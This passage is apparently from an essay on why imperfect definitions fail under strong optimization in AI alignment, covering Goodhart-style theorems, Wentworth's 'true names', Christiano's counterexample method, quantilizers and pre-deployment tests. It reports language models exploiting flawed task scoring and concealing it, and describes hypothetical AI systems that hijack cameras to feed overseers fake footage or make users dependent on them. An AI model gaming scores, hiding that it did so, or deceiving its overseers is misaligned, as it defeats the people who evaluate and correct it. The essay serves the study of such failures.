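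These theorems establish what happens in the long run, but not how soon it happens. Neth reports that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2023 when they trained AI systems against a simplified measure of reward. He also cites Chen and colleagues' 2025 finding that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and conceal it. In both studies, the search had already reached cases where the score diverges from the goal.

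*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most known examples of such exploitation have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this changes as systems become more capable. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to maximize an arbitrary score. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any fixed score for outcomes will produce a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

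The agent in the model finds the policy that maximizes its score, which no real training process does. The theorem is therefore better evidence about where stronger optimization leads than about any current system. It also makes the usual defence of a nearly correct definition harder to apply to AI, because the definition may have worked well on weak systems only because they were weak.

### "True names"

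If stronger optimization breaks imperfect measures, one response is to look for measures that it can't break. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, a 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls these *true names*, meaning mathematical formulations of concepts that keep working however hard somebody optimizes against them.

His example is a secure electronic device that gives off radio signals. Making the signals uncorrelated with the secret activity inside may not protect the secret, because correlation detects only some kinds of relationship. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the secret is 0. If the designers instead ensure that the signal and the secret have zero *mutual information*, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the signal, however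 clever the analysis.

Flint tried defining knowledge as mutual information, but rejected the definition because it implied that a rock in orbit knows about human affairs. Mutual information counts every trace, whether or not anyone could use it, and the same feature that makes it a bad definition of knowledge makes it right for secrecy. So whether a formulation is a "true name" depends on which concept it is supposed to capture.

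A commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two unrelated coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the sample makes them look perfectly related. Wentworth's reply was that small errors do little damage if they are small everywhere. Let u be the true value of an option and v its score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a has the highest score and b the highest true value, then

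u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

If a score is never wrong by more than ε, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. For example, if a score out of 100 is never wrong by more than 2 points, even an unlimited search loses at most 4 points. Larger losses come from measures that are accurate in one region and badly wrong in another.

A yes-or-no definition that is wrong about one case in a million is completely wrong about that case, so it is not a close approximation in Wentworth's sense. Successive definitions can therefore fail on fewer and fewer cases without becoming any safer to optimize. A cruder measure that is slightly wrong everywhere could be a better choice.

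Wentworth's reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since the designers still need reason to believe the error is small everywhere. Another commenter made a more modest case for true names. A device can leak because its designers overlooked a channel, such as vibrations, or because they knew about the channel but not every way to exploit it. The right formulation prevents the second kind of leak, but the designers still have to find all the channels.

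Wentworth wants true names for "optimizer" and "goal" so that engineers can inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend. His test of a proposed true name is whether proofs and experiments show that anything meeting the formulation also has the other properties people expect. This test is more demanding than fitting the known cases, and no existing definition of an optimizer has passed it.

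### Counterexamples that could happen

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also looks for counterexamples, but to methods for building AI. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system and telling a story in which a system trained that way deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one plausible story, he rejects or revises the proposal.

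For instance, suppose an AI system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best ratings. In Christiano's story, the system finds a plan to quietly take control of the cameras and show people a convincing fiction that looks better than anything that could really happen. He doesn't know whether this would occur, but he knows of nothing that rules it out.

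This resembles the method of cases, and in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* Abram Demski, who gave Filan the bottle cap example, calls a closely related procedure the ordinary method of analytic philosophy. But here a counterexample counts if the story could come true, and evidence can settle that. We don't need intuitions about a word to see that something has gone wrong when a machine feeds its owners false pictures. Christiano once described a system that simulates the world atom by atom, but dropped that version after noticing that a computer can't run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A more realistic version raised the same problem.

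Christiano admits that "plausible" is imprecise. He compares his approach to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. But an attacker who reads a message has plainly succeeded, whereas there is no such clear signal for whether a liver is an optimizer.

Demski sees a further reason to take improbable stories seriously. Each may be very unlikely, but if a critic could easily produce a thousand more like it, their combined probability may be too high to ignore. A reader objected that researchers who guard against one speculative danger after another can end up considering only contorted designs and rejecting simple ones that experiments might have shown to be safe. Demski answered that a proposal's defender is free to argue that a danger is unlikely. The method does allow this, but the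 reader's worry is about how people use it in practice. The history of epistemology gives that worry some support, since philosophers were also free to dismiss odd cases and seldom did.

Demski also questions whether researchers need true names. He prefers the example of *quantilizers*, which limit how hard a system optimizes. A quantilizer ranks the options that some ordinary process would produce by score and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best. If one option in 1,000 is misclassified, the chance of picking a misclassified one is at most 1 percent, even if they all score highest and however many options there are. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth could raise that chance to 10 percent. The method usually misses the best option, and it is only as safe as the process that supplies the options, but it lets people use a definition they know is wrong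 about some cases.

### What the definition is for

A definition's failures on contrived cases do the most damage when the definition is used as a training target. Suppose a company borrows the comparative definition of optimization and rewards a household robot for how much better the household runs with the robot than without it. Training could raise this score by making the robot more helpful, but also by making the family helpless without it, for instance if the robot stored everything where only it could find it. Such a robot would meet the definition in the same way as Filan's liver, so that counterexample describes a real way for training to go wrong, even if it looked like a quibble about the word "optimizer".

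A definition can also serve as a test that systems must pass before anyone uses them. If engineers apply it once to a system that nobody designed with the test in mind, the test's ordinary error rate is a reasonable guide. Suppose it passes every safe system and only one dangerous system in 100. If half of all candidates are dangerous, about 1 percent of those that pass will be dangerous. But if 999 candidates in 1,000 are dangerous and the engineers keep training new ones until one passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 91 percent, because discarding the failures selects for dangerous systems that the test misses.

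A second test that engineers never use for selection can catch some of these systems, provided its errors are different. Engineers may also have to replace a test once systems have learned to pass it. Neth thinks that changing a test of intelligence after an AI system passes it, which some call moving the goalposts, is often a reasonable way to update an imperfect measure. The change is more convincing if people can say what the old test failed to detect, since otherwise they could reject any result they disliked.

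When a theorem uses a definition as a premise, a mismatch between that definition and the ordinary concept can't make the theorem false. If someone proves that everything meeting a definition of "agent" has a certain weakness, the result also holds for bottle caps if they meet the definition. A definition that is too weak, and so includes things that aren't agents, only makes such a theorem harder to prove. A definition that is too strong is more dangerous because it excludes some real agents, and people may rely on the theorem as though it covered them. Training could even produce agents that the definition excludes, if the weakness lowers their score.

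Failures on far-fetched cases hardly matter for a definition that only describes, as in a dictionary or a survey of animal behavior, because nobody is searching for things that meet it. Most definitions of knowledge are roughly in this position, but not entirely, because people who want to be believed have always had a reason to imitate the signs of knowledge, such as confidence, a title or a fluent explanation. A definition built from those signs might be right about nearly everyone and still regularly credit swindlers with knowledge they lack.
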